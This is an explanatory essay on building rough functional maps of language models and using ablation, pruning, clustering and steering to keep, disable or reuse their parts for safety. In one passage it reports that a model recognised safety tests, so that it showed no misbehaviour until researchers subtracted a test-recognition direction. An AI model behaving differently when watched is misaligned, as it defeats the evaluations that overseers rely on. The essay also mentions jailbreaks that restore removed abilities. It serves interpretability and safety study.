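# Using rough functional maps of a neural network to keep, disable or reuse its parts

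## The proposal and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically. Nobody designs the finished program, so nobody knows in advance which parts serve which purpose. A functional map provides some of this knowledge by recording which components matter for which abilities or behaviours. It need not explain how those components work. A component here means any part that an engineer can switch off separately, from a single weight to a large block.

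Several AI safety researchers have proposed that such a map could be useful even when it is rough and incomplete. Someone who knows roughly which part does what can choose which parts run. There are three ways to use that choice:

- Keep only what one job needs. A model that sorts insurance claims could lose the components that matter for chemistry or poetry.
- Disable something unwanted. *LLM Modularity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to separate coding from other text in two of Meta's language models, by deleting the components that were active on one and not on the other.
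- Reuse a part. A law firm could take the components that matter for Spanish, train only those on Spanish contracts, and leave the rest of the model as it was.

Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see what changes. Pruning is permanent ablation. A module is a group of components that together carry out one function.

### What a transformer contains

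Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the incoming vector $x$ into $x''$ in two moves:

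$x' = x + \sum_h A_h$, then $x'' = x' + \sum_j a_j v_j$

The first sum runs over the attention heads. Each head fetches information from earlier tokens, so that a verb, for instance, can agree with a subject six words back. The second sum runs over the feed-forward neurons. Neuron $j$ computes a number $a_j$, its activation, from $x'$ and adds $a_j v_j$ to the stream, where $v_j$ is the neuron's own fixed vector. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) counts 458,752 of these neurons in Mistral-7B, a small model. Some models instead have several feed-forward networks in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

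Every part only adds to the stream, so ablating a neuron by setting $a_j$ to zero removes one term from the sum and leaves the contributions of the other neurons in that layer unchanged. The effect spreads because later layers work from the changed total.

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. The formula doesn't reward dividing the work neatly among parts of the network, so experiments are needed to find out whether modules form anyway.

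### Ngo's argument from the brain

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued for rough maps in a short 2021 essay, "Emergent Modularity and Safety". He noted that neuroscientists have tied language use, memory consolidation and emotional responses to particular regions of the brain, often without knowing much about how those regions work. Ngo argued that brains and artificial networks are similar enough for knowledge of one to be a good starting point for thinking about the other, so researchers should expect to find such regions in networks too.

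An engineer can build a modular system by joining several networks that each train on a different objective. Ngo called this architectural modularity and set it aside to focus on emergent modularity, where a single network develops modules during training. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described mental modules that don't share their information, but Ngo's looser definition lets modules share it freely.

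Emergent modularity in Ngo's sense requires two things. First, the weights must form structural modules, which are sets of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. Researchers can look for these with graph-clustering methods. Second, the structural modules must correspond to functions. Ngo called the evidence for this mixed. Chris Olah and colleagues had found small circuits in trained networks whose functions a person could follow, but also neurons that each fired for several unrelated reasons. The effects of brain lesions were evidence in favour, if one accepted the comparison with brains.

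If both conditions hold, developers could make a network safer by finding the module responsible for an unwanted kind of thinking, perhaps goal-directed agency or deception, and setting its weights to zero. Ngo called this "module pruning". He thought it much more achievable than reading a network's specific thoughts, because very crude monitoring of neural activity might be enough to locate a module.

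Cutting out a large piece of a network will also hurt the abilities people want, so Ngo added a second step, retraining. He gave the example of offensive language, which developers cannot remove from a corpus the size of the internet and which a model trained on that corpus learns to repeat. Developers could zero out the neurons most responsible, then continue training on a smaller, more trustworthy corpus, so that the model would regain its general competence without relearning the offensive language. He expected the same approach to suit agents that learn aggression or deception by training among other agents. The plan only works if the wanted abilities come back and the unwanted module does not, which Ngo presented as a possibility, without experimental evidence. He also suggested, as a highly speculative idea, training in some misbehaviour on purpose so as to cut it out afterwards.

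He cautioned that the application depended on structural modules turning out to implement functional ones, and that people should be very uncertain whether advanced AI systems will have modules that match the skills they care about.

Readers criticized the comparison to brains. Commenters pointed out that researchers have every weight of an artificial network and can compute gradients through it, while nobody can even simulate a brain, so we might come to understand the two in quite different ways. Ngo had opened by telling readers to expect to understand networks much as we understand brains, except where they had specific reasons to think otherwise. Critics replied that the claim relied mostly on the exception, since with the same exception one could say it of houses. They wanted a list of the particular similarities and what each implied. Ngo weakened the opening, though he said he still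 believed the original. A more sympathetic reader thought he could drop the comparison, since there was already direct evidence of modularity in trained networks.

One comment gave a reason to expect brains and artificial networks to differ. In a brain, neighbouring neurons communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which alone could cause neurons to cluster. In a standard network layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and distance has no effect on communication.

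A related theory in neuroscience is that brains specialise to save energy. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation in transformers, which face no such pressure from energy or distance. They took six models of 24 to 123 billion weights and 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. For each task, they picked out the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains, so specialisation evidently does not require pressure to save energy.

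The neurons for the four domains were concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, but few belonged to more than one domain. *Growing Brains*, by Liu, Khona and colleagues, describes something similar in recurrent networks, an older design that feeds its own state back to itself. Neurons in these networks specialise by function, but the specialised groups are not spatially compact or strongly interconnected as they are in brains. The objection about distance is therefore a bigger problem for Ngo's structural modules than for his functional ones. A functional map can do without structural modules, but researchers then can't find the modules by looking at the wiring. Béna's (2026) doctoral thesis on modularity still describes the mechanisms that link structure to function as poorly understood.

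A network also may not have a functional module for a given domain. Armstrong and colleagues measured how each neuron divides its activity among four domains, in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, about 1% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one domain. When the domains were groups of academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons did. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, so the information was present without a dedicated set of neurons. They argue that modules form when domains in the training text use different tokens. Chinese and Python share few tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs.

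This is hard to reconcile with the result of Han and colleagues, whose reasoning domains mostly share the English language. The two groups studied models of different sizes and chose neurons differently, one by estimated effect on the answer and the other by level of activity. Either difference could explain the disagreement. If Armstrong and colleagues have the right explanation, deception is a poor candidate for a module, because lies use the same words as true statements.

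### What a partial map can and cannot give

Reverse engineering is the ambitious alternative to a map. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, defines its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Google DeepMind's interpretability team pursued that aim for years and then turned away from it. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse engineering as still far out of reach, for several reasons. Networks store many features on top of one another. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, an effect known as self-repair, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Tools that rewrite activations as cleaner features leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Models also now work through long runs of sampled text and calls to outside software,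 so researchers have much more of the algorithm to recover.

A functional map requires much less than an explanation of how each component works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats finding the components that fill a given role as a different task from working out what each component does. Someone deciding whether to delete a set of coding neurons needs to know whether the deletion ruins the model's code and spares its other work. They can measure both from the model's behavior, without knowing how the neurons keep track of a loop.

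The DeepMind team gives an example of useful partial knowledge. Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misbehaviour rate of 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, derived from them a direction associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%, though the researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside the model. The example supports the use of partial knowledge in general better than it supports maps, since the researchers altered a direction in the activations and never identified a set of components. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of mechanistic understanding, arguing that such understanding makes it much easier to find out what is happening in a model.

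A functional map cannot reveal the content of a particular thought. It can show that certain neurons matter for reasoning about people, but not what a model has concluded about the person it is talking to. It also cannot guarantee that the parts it leaves blank are unimportant. Researchers draw the map from the tasks they thought to test, and a component with no effect on those tasks may matter a great deal on an input that nobody tried. Self-repair makes this worse, because a component will look unimportant when researchers ablate it if other components take over its work.

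### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and entanglement

Olah and colleagues found polysemantic neurons, which fire for unrelated reasons. An image classifier might have one that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A map can't label such a neuron with a single function.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can use far more features (properties of the input, such as "this is French" or "this is a date") than it has neurons. Each feature can have its own direction across many neurons, and these directions can overlap slightly because few features are present at any moment.

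An example with two neurons and three features shows how this affects ablation. The features point in directions 120 degrees apart: $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-\frac{1}{2}, \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $C = (-\frac{1}{2}, -\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activations and its direction. When only $B$ is present, the reading for $B$ is 1 and the reading for $A$ is $-\frac{1}{2}$, a false signal that a later neuron can discard by ignoring negative values. If an engineer ablates the first neuron to remove $A$, $A$ disappears completely, but the readings for $B$ and $C$, when each is present alone, fall from 1 to $\frac{3}{4}$.

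That damage is a case of entanglement, which means that wanted and unwanted functions share components, so removing one harms the other. Researchers measure entanglement with two datasets. The forget set exercises the function they want to remove, and the retain set exercises everything they want to preserve.

Entanglement can also arise because two functions need the same computation. Armstrong and colleagues masked the neurons most selective for code and then gave the models school-level mathematics problems written in English. Llama-3.2-3B solved 37.3% of the problems before masking, 5.3% with the code neurons masked, and 29.3% with the same number of random neurons masked. Across the three models, masking code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than masking random neurons did. The experiment does not settle whether code and mathematics depend on a common procedure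 or merely have features packed into the same neurons. A finer map, based on features instead of neurons, might separate two functions that only share neurons, but it would not help if they share a procedure.

### Casper's case for scoped models

Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* (2023) proposes something close to Ngo's pruning, but its starting point is the failures of ordinary safety training rather than the structure of networks. Language models keep abilities that their developers have tried to train away. Prompts known as jailbreaks bring those abilities back, and so does fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data, sometimes as few as ten examples. Casper argues that fine-tuning rewards outward behaviour and barely changes the mechanisms underneath, so it acts like a thin wrapper around whatever the model first learned.

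Casper proposed scoping, the idea that a model for a high-stakes job should know only what the job requires. Passive scoping, which corresponds to "keep" in the terms used above, works like a whitelist and makes the model incapable of anything outside its task. Active scoping, which corresponds to "disable", works like a blacklist and removes particular abilities. Casper's main motive was to prevent failures that nobody can anticipate or provoke before release. He reasoned that a model with fewer spare abilities has fewer ways to go wrong. This favours passive scoping, because a blacklist can only include dangers that somebody has already thought of.

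Casper's agenda does not depend on modules, and most of the methods he lists need no map. Developers can filter the training data so that the model is never trained on the unwanted material. He considered this powerful and underrated, but worried that a model may learn harmful things from data that look harmless and that strict filtering may leave it too weak to be useful. Developers can also compress a model while preserving its performance on the target task alone, which tends to remove other abilities, or train it to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. Only edits and lesions need a functional map, because some tool must first identify what to cut. A map therefore has to offer some advantage over methods that do without one, and data filtering is the usual comparison.

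*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, including Casper, 2025) notes that research on making models forget has concentrated on privacy and the removal of data. A dangerous subject is harder to isolate than a person's records. When a reader suggested practising on fictional worlds with clean boundaries, such as Harry Potter, Casper answered that those boundaries might be a drawback. The subjects that matter for safety are ones like biotechnology, and it would be a concern if removing biotechnology also removed mathematics and physics.

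He first divided the targets into facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. He added skills after a commenter said that GPT-4's ability to program does not reduce to a list of facts. The same commenter raised a difficulty about tendencies. A model that has lost its dishonesty should still understand what dishonesty is and notice when a person is lying to it, but telling lies and detecting them use some of the same knowledge.

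## Drawing a first map from activity and wiring

Researchers can easily collect two kinds of evidence about what the parts of a trained model do. They can run the model and record which components become active on which texts, and they can inspect its weights to see which components connect strongly to each other.

### Functional localisers

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a functional localiser. The person reads sentences in a scanner, then lists of made-up words that can be pronounced but mean nothing. Regions that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. Reading the made-up words, which serve as the control, involves about as much visual processing and letter recognition as reading the sentences, so subtracting the response to them leaves mostly the response to language.

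*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same contrast to 18 language models. It identified the units that best separated sentences from lists of non-words, and showed that ablating them damaged language performance more than ablating the same number of other units. The method worked less well for reasoning, where Han and colleagues describe its results as mixed.

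Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tried again with much more data. They looked for units that matter for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write target texts that require the ability, and control texts that resemble them but don't. In one target story, someone moves a man's keys while he is out running, and the question is where he will look first. In a control story, a transit agency changes a bus time after printing the schedule, and the question is what the old schedule shows. Both stories contain outdated information, but only the first contains a false belief.
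2. Run every text through the model and record each unit's activation at the last token before the answer. A unit here is one of the numbers in the vector that a layer passes on.
3. For each unit, compare its activations on the two sets of texts with a t-statistic.
4. Keep the units with a statistically significant difference. If these make up more than 1% of all units, keep only the 1% with the largest differences in either direction.

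The t-statistic for a unit is

$t = \dfrac{\bar a_T - \bar a_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}$

where $\bar a_T$ and $\bar a_C$ are its mean activations on the target and control texts, $s_T$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of texts. Suppose there are 100 texts of each kind and the means differ by 0.3. If both standard deviations are 1, then $t$ is about 2.1. If they are 0.2, then $t$ is about 10.6, because the same difference now stands out from the noise. In a model with 100,000 units, about 5,000 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance, so the test needs a correction for the number of comparisons.

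Tsvilodub and colleagues built four sets of stories about false beliefs, communicative intent, beliefs in economic games and moral intent. GPT-5 wrote the 1,400 texts, modelled on stories from earlier brain-scanning experiments. The researchers then ablated the selected units in 20 models by setting them to zero. As a comparison, they ablated the same number of units with the smallest differences between target and control.

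Averaged over all models and localisers, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks and on pragmatics tasks, which test understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Accuracy on two general language benchmarks did not credibly fall. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share units.

However, the comparison ablation did nearly as much harm. On the regression's scale, the estimated loss on theory-of-mind tasks was 0.25 relative to the intact model, but only 0.06 relative to the comparison, so about three quarters of the damage came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones. The effect on pragmatics was not credibly larger than the effect on the language benchmarks. In further tests, ablation harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where, about as much as it harmed the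 social tasks, so "theory of mind" may be too narrow a label for these units.

The size of a contrast depends heavily on how closely the control condition matches the target condition. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) ran three localisers on one model, which they had fine-tuned so that neighbouring units on a simulated sheet respond alike. They measured selectivity as $d'$, the gap between two mean responses in standard deviations. It was 1.39 for sentences against non-words, 0.54 for arithmetic against questions about stories, and 0.15 for false beliefs against outdated photographs, all highly significant. But sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, while the belief and photograph questions differ in little except whether they concern a belief. Part of the strong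 result for language may therefore reflect the looser control.

### How sparse autoencoders work

A localiser can only find units for an ability that somebody has already named. The alternative is to group components by their behaviour first and name the groups afterwards. Polysemantic neurons are hard to group because each belongs in several groups, so some researchers group sparse autoencoder features instead.

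A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. It takes a vector $h$ from the residual stream and processes it in two steps:

$a = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$, then $\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f a_f d_f$

The first step computes an activation $a_f$ for every feature, and the function $\phi$ sets the low ones to zero. The second step rebuilds the vector by summing the features' directions $d_f$, each multiplied by its activation. The $b$ terms are fixed offsets. In a common version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f a_f$. The first term penalises differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one, and the second discourages having many features active. Nobody specifies the features in advance. A person or a language model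 labels each one later by reading texts that activate it.

The earlier example shows why this can undo superposition and recover three separate features from two neurons. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the directions $A$, $B$ and $C$ and uses them in both steps, with offsets of zero, and $\phi$ sets negative values to zero. When only $B$ is present, the raw readings for the three features are $-\frac{1}{2}$, $1$ and $-\frac{1}{2}$. Applying $\phi$ changes these to 0, 1 and 0, so the rebuilt vector is exactly $B$.

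When $A$ and $B$ are present together, the raw readings are $\frac{1}{2}$, $\frac{1}{2}$ and $-1$. The autoencoder identifies the right two features, but the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original. The autoencoder reconstructs vectors well only when few features overlap, and no feature accounts for the remaining error.

### NeuroCogMap

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used such features to map three small models: Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma2-2B, existing autoencoders provided 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000. The researchers collected benchmark datasets from the literature on language models, ran each model on them, and recorded how active every feature was on each sentence of the answers.

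They discarded features that were almost never active and those that responded to nearly everything. They then clustered the rest by assigning each feature to the group whose average activity pattern was most like its own. A small penalty discouraged groups from spreading over distant layers. They call these groups parcels, a term from brain atlases. A language model read the texts that activated each parcel most and wrote a description and a name for it, such as "Contradiction Analysis".

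The map of Gemma2-2B has 270 parcels. Sun and colleagues chose that number by scoring every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 on three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The gap statistic, which measures how much tighter the clusters are than clusters in random data would be, made up 40% of the score. Another 30% came from a language model's rating of how specific and faithful the parcel descriptions were, and the last 30% from how seldom the descriptions repeated each other. The score peaked at 0.771 with 270 parcels. Using 270 parcels is a reasonable compromise between detail and redundancy, but the score doesn't show that the model has 270 functions, because the researchers chose the weights, the ratings depend on a language model's judgement, and the peak lies near the top of the range they tried.

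To check whether the parcels were coherent, the researchers took the ten texts that activated each parcel most and measured how similar their meanings were. The average similarity was 0.638 within a parcel and 0.433 between parcels, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some difference was to be expected, since the clustering had grouped features that respond to the same sentences. A test on 40 held-out datasets is more persuasive. A language model used only the written descriptions to predict which parcels would be most active on new examples. Its predictions were more accurate than those made with random clusters, keywords alone or a map built from neurons. The last comparison suggests the autoencoders are worth the extra work.

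Parcels also matched to some extent across models. Sun and colleagues paired parcels with similar descriptions and found that activity in one predicted activity in its partner much better than in a random parcel. They call the organisation "partly conserved", but two of the three models belong to the same family, so the evidence for this is still limited.

The intervention tests used steering, which adds something to the residual stream while the model runs:

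$h' = h + \gamma \sum_{f} m_f d_f$

The sum covers the features of one parcel in that layer, and $m_f$ is the highest recorded activation of feature $f$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 strengthens the parcel, and $-1$ suppresses it. Strengthening a parcel tended to move the model's answers towards the parcel's description. The scoring was generous, because it took the best result from several strengths and excluded answers that did not change.

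Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But the researchers had linked parcels to capabilities partly based on the effects of steering, so this was not an independent test. Suppression is also harsher than ablation because it subtracts a feature's maximum activation even where the feature was inactive, which can push the stream into a state that the model would never reach by itself.

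Sun and colleagues then compared parcel activity in normal responses with activity in four kinds of faulty response: hallucination, social bias, failure to refuse harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving users the answer they seem to want). They trained a simple classifier on the differences and measured its performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For hallucination, it averaged 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in Gemma2-9B-IT. For failed refusals, it reached 0.99 in both models. But the classifier uses activity over the finished answer, and by then a refusal is easy to tell apart from a set of harmful instructions.

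Steering was more useful, raising Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. These figures don't show whether the steered model still answers harmless requests.

Sycophantic and independent answers differed more in parcels associated with controlling behaviour than in parcels associated with representing facts. Sun and colleagues infer that the model keeps the right belief but fails to regulate what it expresses. The difference in average activity can suggest parcels to steer, but it does not identify parts whose removal would end sycophancy. The researchers describe the capabilities they study as distributed constructs "rather than localized modules", and they don't claim to have solved alignment.

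### Grouping neurons by their connections

A network's weights form a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the edge $w_{ij}$ between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. Two measures score how well a proposed grouping of the nodes fits Ngo's definition of structural modules.

The normalised cut adds up, for each group $X_i$, the share of its connections that leave it:

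$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \dfrac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges between the group and everything outside it. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the total strength of its edges. A low value of the measure indicates clear modules. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines the measure this way, while *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves it, without changing which grouping is best.

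The modularity measure $Q$ compares the connections inside groups with the number that chance would produce:

$Q = \dfrac{1}{2m}\sum_{v,w}\left(A_{vw} - \dfrac{k_v k_w}{2m}\right)\delta(c_v, c_w)$

Here $A_{vw}$ is the strength of the edge between nodes $v$ and $w$, $k_v$ is the degree of $v$, and $m$ is the total strength of all edges. $\delta(c_v, c_w)$ is 1 if $v$ and $w$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_v k_w / 2m$ is the expected edge strength between $v$ and $w$ if edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. A high $Q$ means the network has clear modules.

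In a network of six neurons, $A$, $B$ and $C$ all connect to each other, as do $D$, $E$ and $F$, and a single edge joins $C$ to $D$. All seven edges have strength 1. $C$ and $D$ have degree 3 and the others have degree 2, for a total of 14. If the groups are the two triangles, each has a volume of 7 and one edge leaving it, so the normalised cut is $\frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.29$. Each triangle contains $\frac{3}{7}$ of the edges, compared with $(\frac{7}{14})^2 = \frac{1}{4}$ expected by chance, so $Q = 2(\frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4}) \approx 0.36$.

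Swapping $C$ and $D$ gives the groups $A, B, D$ and $C, E, F$. Five edges then run between the groups, and only one lies within each. The normalised cut rises to $\frac{10}{7} \approx 1.43$ and $Q$ falls to $2(\frac{1}{7} - \frac{1}{4}) \approx -0.21$, so the split into triangles is better by both measures.

A real network has too many possible groupings to try, so researchers use spectral clustering, which finds a good grouping but doesn't guarantee the best one. The method builds a matrix called the Laplacian, with the nodes' degrees on the diagonal and minus the edge strengths elsewhere, and divides each row by that node's degree. It then computes the first few eigenvectors, which assign similar numbers to nodes that are strongly connected to each other. For the six neurons, the second eigenvector is roughly $(1, 1, 0.59, -0.59, -1, -1)$, and its signs separate the two triangles. To find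 more than two groups, researchers give each node one number from each of several eigenvectors and use an ordinary clustering algorithm to group the nodes by those numbers.

Filan and colleagues applied this to older kinds of network in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They divided each network into 12 groups and computed the normalised cut. A few very large weights could be enough to produce a low value, so they shuffled the weights within each layer to make 50 random networks for comparison. The trained networks were often more clusterable than their shuffled versions, which suggests that training arranges the weights in clusters to some degree, though the measure doesn't show what the clusters do.

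Edge strength is also an imperfect guide to communication between neurons. Two strong connections into the same neuron can cancel each other out, and a strong connection from a rarely active neuron transmits little signal. Connections are harder to identify in transformers, because neurons communicate through the shared residual stream and almost any neuron can influence any later one. One can still estimate a connection by checking how closely the direction one part writes to matches the direction a later part reads from. Sun and colleagues did this for their features and averaged the results to get connections between parcels.

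### Grouping neurons that fire together

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by basing the edges on activity. MoEfication, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, connects two feed-forward neurons in a layer more strongly the more often they are active on the same inputs. It then divides the layer into groups of equal size, keeping strongly connected neurons together where possible. Each group becomes an expert that a router can select. MoEfication was designed to save computation, so it doesn't label the groups.

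Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched for groups across all layers at once. They made a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every text, and divided the rows and columns into $K$ matching pairs, each a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of texts $S_k$. Their algorithm tries to maximise the average activity within the pairs multiplied by a balance score:

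$B = \dfrac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}$

Without the balance score $B$, the search tends to produce one huge group and several tiny ones. $B$ is 50 when two pairs cover 50 cells of the table each, but only about 2 when one covers 99 cells and the other covers 1. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever group raises the total most, then does the same with the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

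In three Qwen2.5 models, the groups corresponded to recognisable subjects. With 10 groups in the 3-billion-weight model, one covered algorithmic programming and another writing. With 20, programming split into areas such as debugging and system programming, and writing into creative, formal and professional. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a text's category from the average activity of each group. In the largest model, with 20 groups, the classifier was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the best standard clustering method.

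That is a small gain, and the test is weak evidence for a functional map, because Armstrong and colleagues could also read a question's subject from the activations of models that had no neurons dedicated to a subject. The method also has to put every neuron in exactly one group, so it will produce modules whether or not the model has them. Yu and colleagues didn't ablate the groups to see whether the corresponding abilities disappeared.

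*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) gives a less tidy picture of Llama 2 and two related models. The researchers worked with whole weight matrices, such as one of the matrices in a layer's attention heads. They had ChatGPT label the skills required by each question in 174 datasets, then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix survived. They combined the two records to link skills to matrices, and counted two matrices as connected if they were linked to the same skills. Finally, they applied the Louvain method, which searches for groups with a high $Q$.

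Each resulting community of matrices had a distinct mix of skills, but skills from the same cognitive science category, such as memory or social cognition, were spread across communities. Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on datasets that matched a community's skills. Training only that community changed its weights more than training a random set of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the matrices worked best, so training a part alone may be a poor way to reuse it.

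Han and colleagues found almost the opposite when they grouped tasks by the neurons they depend on. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their most important neurons, tasks in different domains shared 3.0%, and clustering the tasks by this overlap largely recovered the four domains. The size of the components probably explains much of the disagreement, because a single weight matrix in a 7-billion-weight model holds millions of weights and can contain neurons for both arithmetic and social reasoning. Han and colleagues also used much larger models. When they tested GPT-2, which is old and weak, they found only a division between language and everything else.

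### Choosing the unit and the grain

The best unit depends on what the engineer will use the map for. To make a model smaller, the units must be parts that can be deleted, such as neurons, heads or experts. A feature of a sparse autoencoder is a direction spread over many neurons, so deleting it doesn't shrink the model, but it may be the better choice for steering. The units in the theory-of-mind study are single positions in the residual stream. Each holds a sum of contributions from every earlier layer, so zeroing one removes contributions from many components at once. This may partly explain why the comparison ablation did so much harm.

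Grain involves a similar trade-off. Large groups are easier to label and test, but they are more likely to mix wanted and unwanted functions. Small groups can separate those functions, but each needs enough test texts to distinguish a real difference from noise. An engineer who wants to remove coding ability doesn't need a map that separates debugging from system programming, but one who wants to remove only the ability to write malware might need a finer map than any of these. It is safer to check whether a conclusion holds at several grains, as Han and colleagues did by repeating their analysis with 0.05% to 5% of neurons.

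At any level of detail, a map from activity or wiring is a hypothesis about function. A component can be active during a task without contributing to the answer, just as a car's speedometer moves whenever the car does. A localiser can also miss a component that the task requires, if the control texts activate it equally. Even a reliable difference in activity can mislead. The units selected by Tsvilodub and colleagues' localiser for moral intent responded differently to new target and control texts in at least nine out of ten repeated tests, among the most reliable results in the study. Yet ablating them did not credibly impair theory of mind more than ablating the comparison units did.

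## Testing the map by switching parts off

Ablation tests how a component affects a network's predictions by switching it off. A researcher runs the model on the same text with and without the component and compares the losses. Because the text and the remaining weights don't change, switching off the component must have caused any difference. Measuring how much worse the model predicts code without a neuron therefore gives causal evidence, whereas finding that the neuron is active on code shows only a correlation. The causal result still depends on what replaces the component, which texts the researcher uses, and which other components are still running.

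### Ablation and attribution scores

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, define the ablation score of a group of weights $g$ as

$s_g = \left|\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\right]\right|$

Here $D$ is the kind of text under study, $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the full set of weights, and $\theta_g^*$ is the same set with the group ablated. For a neuron, the group is the weights leading into and out of it. Because of the absolute value, a component that makes the model worse can score as high as one that makes it better, so anyone deciding what to remove should keep the sign to tell them apart.

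These scores are expensive to compute. Scoring each of Mistral-7B's 458,752 feed-forward neurons on 1,000 texts takes about 459 million runs of the model. The attribution score is a cheaper estimate:

$\hat s_g = \left|\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot(\theta_g^* - \theta)\right| = \left|\sum_{i \in g}\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(-\theta_i)\right|$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial\theta$ gives the slope of the loss for every weight. Multiplying each slope by the change ablation would make to that weight gives a predicted change in loss. The same gradient, averaged over the 1,000 texts, can be used for every neuron in the model.

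The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, so it can be wrong where the loss curves. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as $L = (w-1)^2$, and training has reached the best value, $w = 1$. Ablating the weight by setting it to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at $w = 1$ is zero, so the attribution score is zero too. Training pushes the slopes of the whole network, averaged over all the training text, close to zero, even for parts that matter a lot. The slopes on code alone are usually larger, because the weights were trained to fit other text as well as code. In Llama-3.2-1B, Michaud and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between attribution scores and true ablation scores on Python files.

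A method based on integrated gradients reduces the error by measuring the slope at several points on the way to the ablated value. In the example, the slopes at $w$ = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 average $-1$. Multiplying this by the change in the weight, also $-1$, gives the correct answer of 1. This takes about five times as much computation as a single gradient. It is sensible to screen all the components with a gradient method and then actually ablate the leading candidates.

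### What to put in place of the component

Switching a component off means giving it some other value, and zero isn't always a neutral choice. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 4 on nine texts out of ten and 0 on the tenth. For this neuron, 0 is a signal that the text is unusual. The common kinds of ablation treat it differently:

| Ablation | Replacement | Value for this neuron | Suitable when |
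|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | the component normally rests at zero |
| Mean | its average over a dataset | 3.6 | its values cluster around the average |
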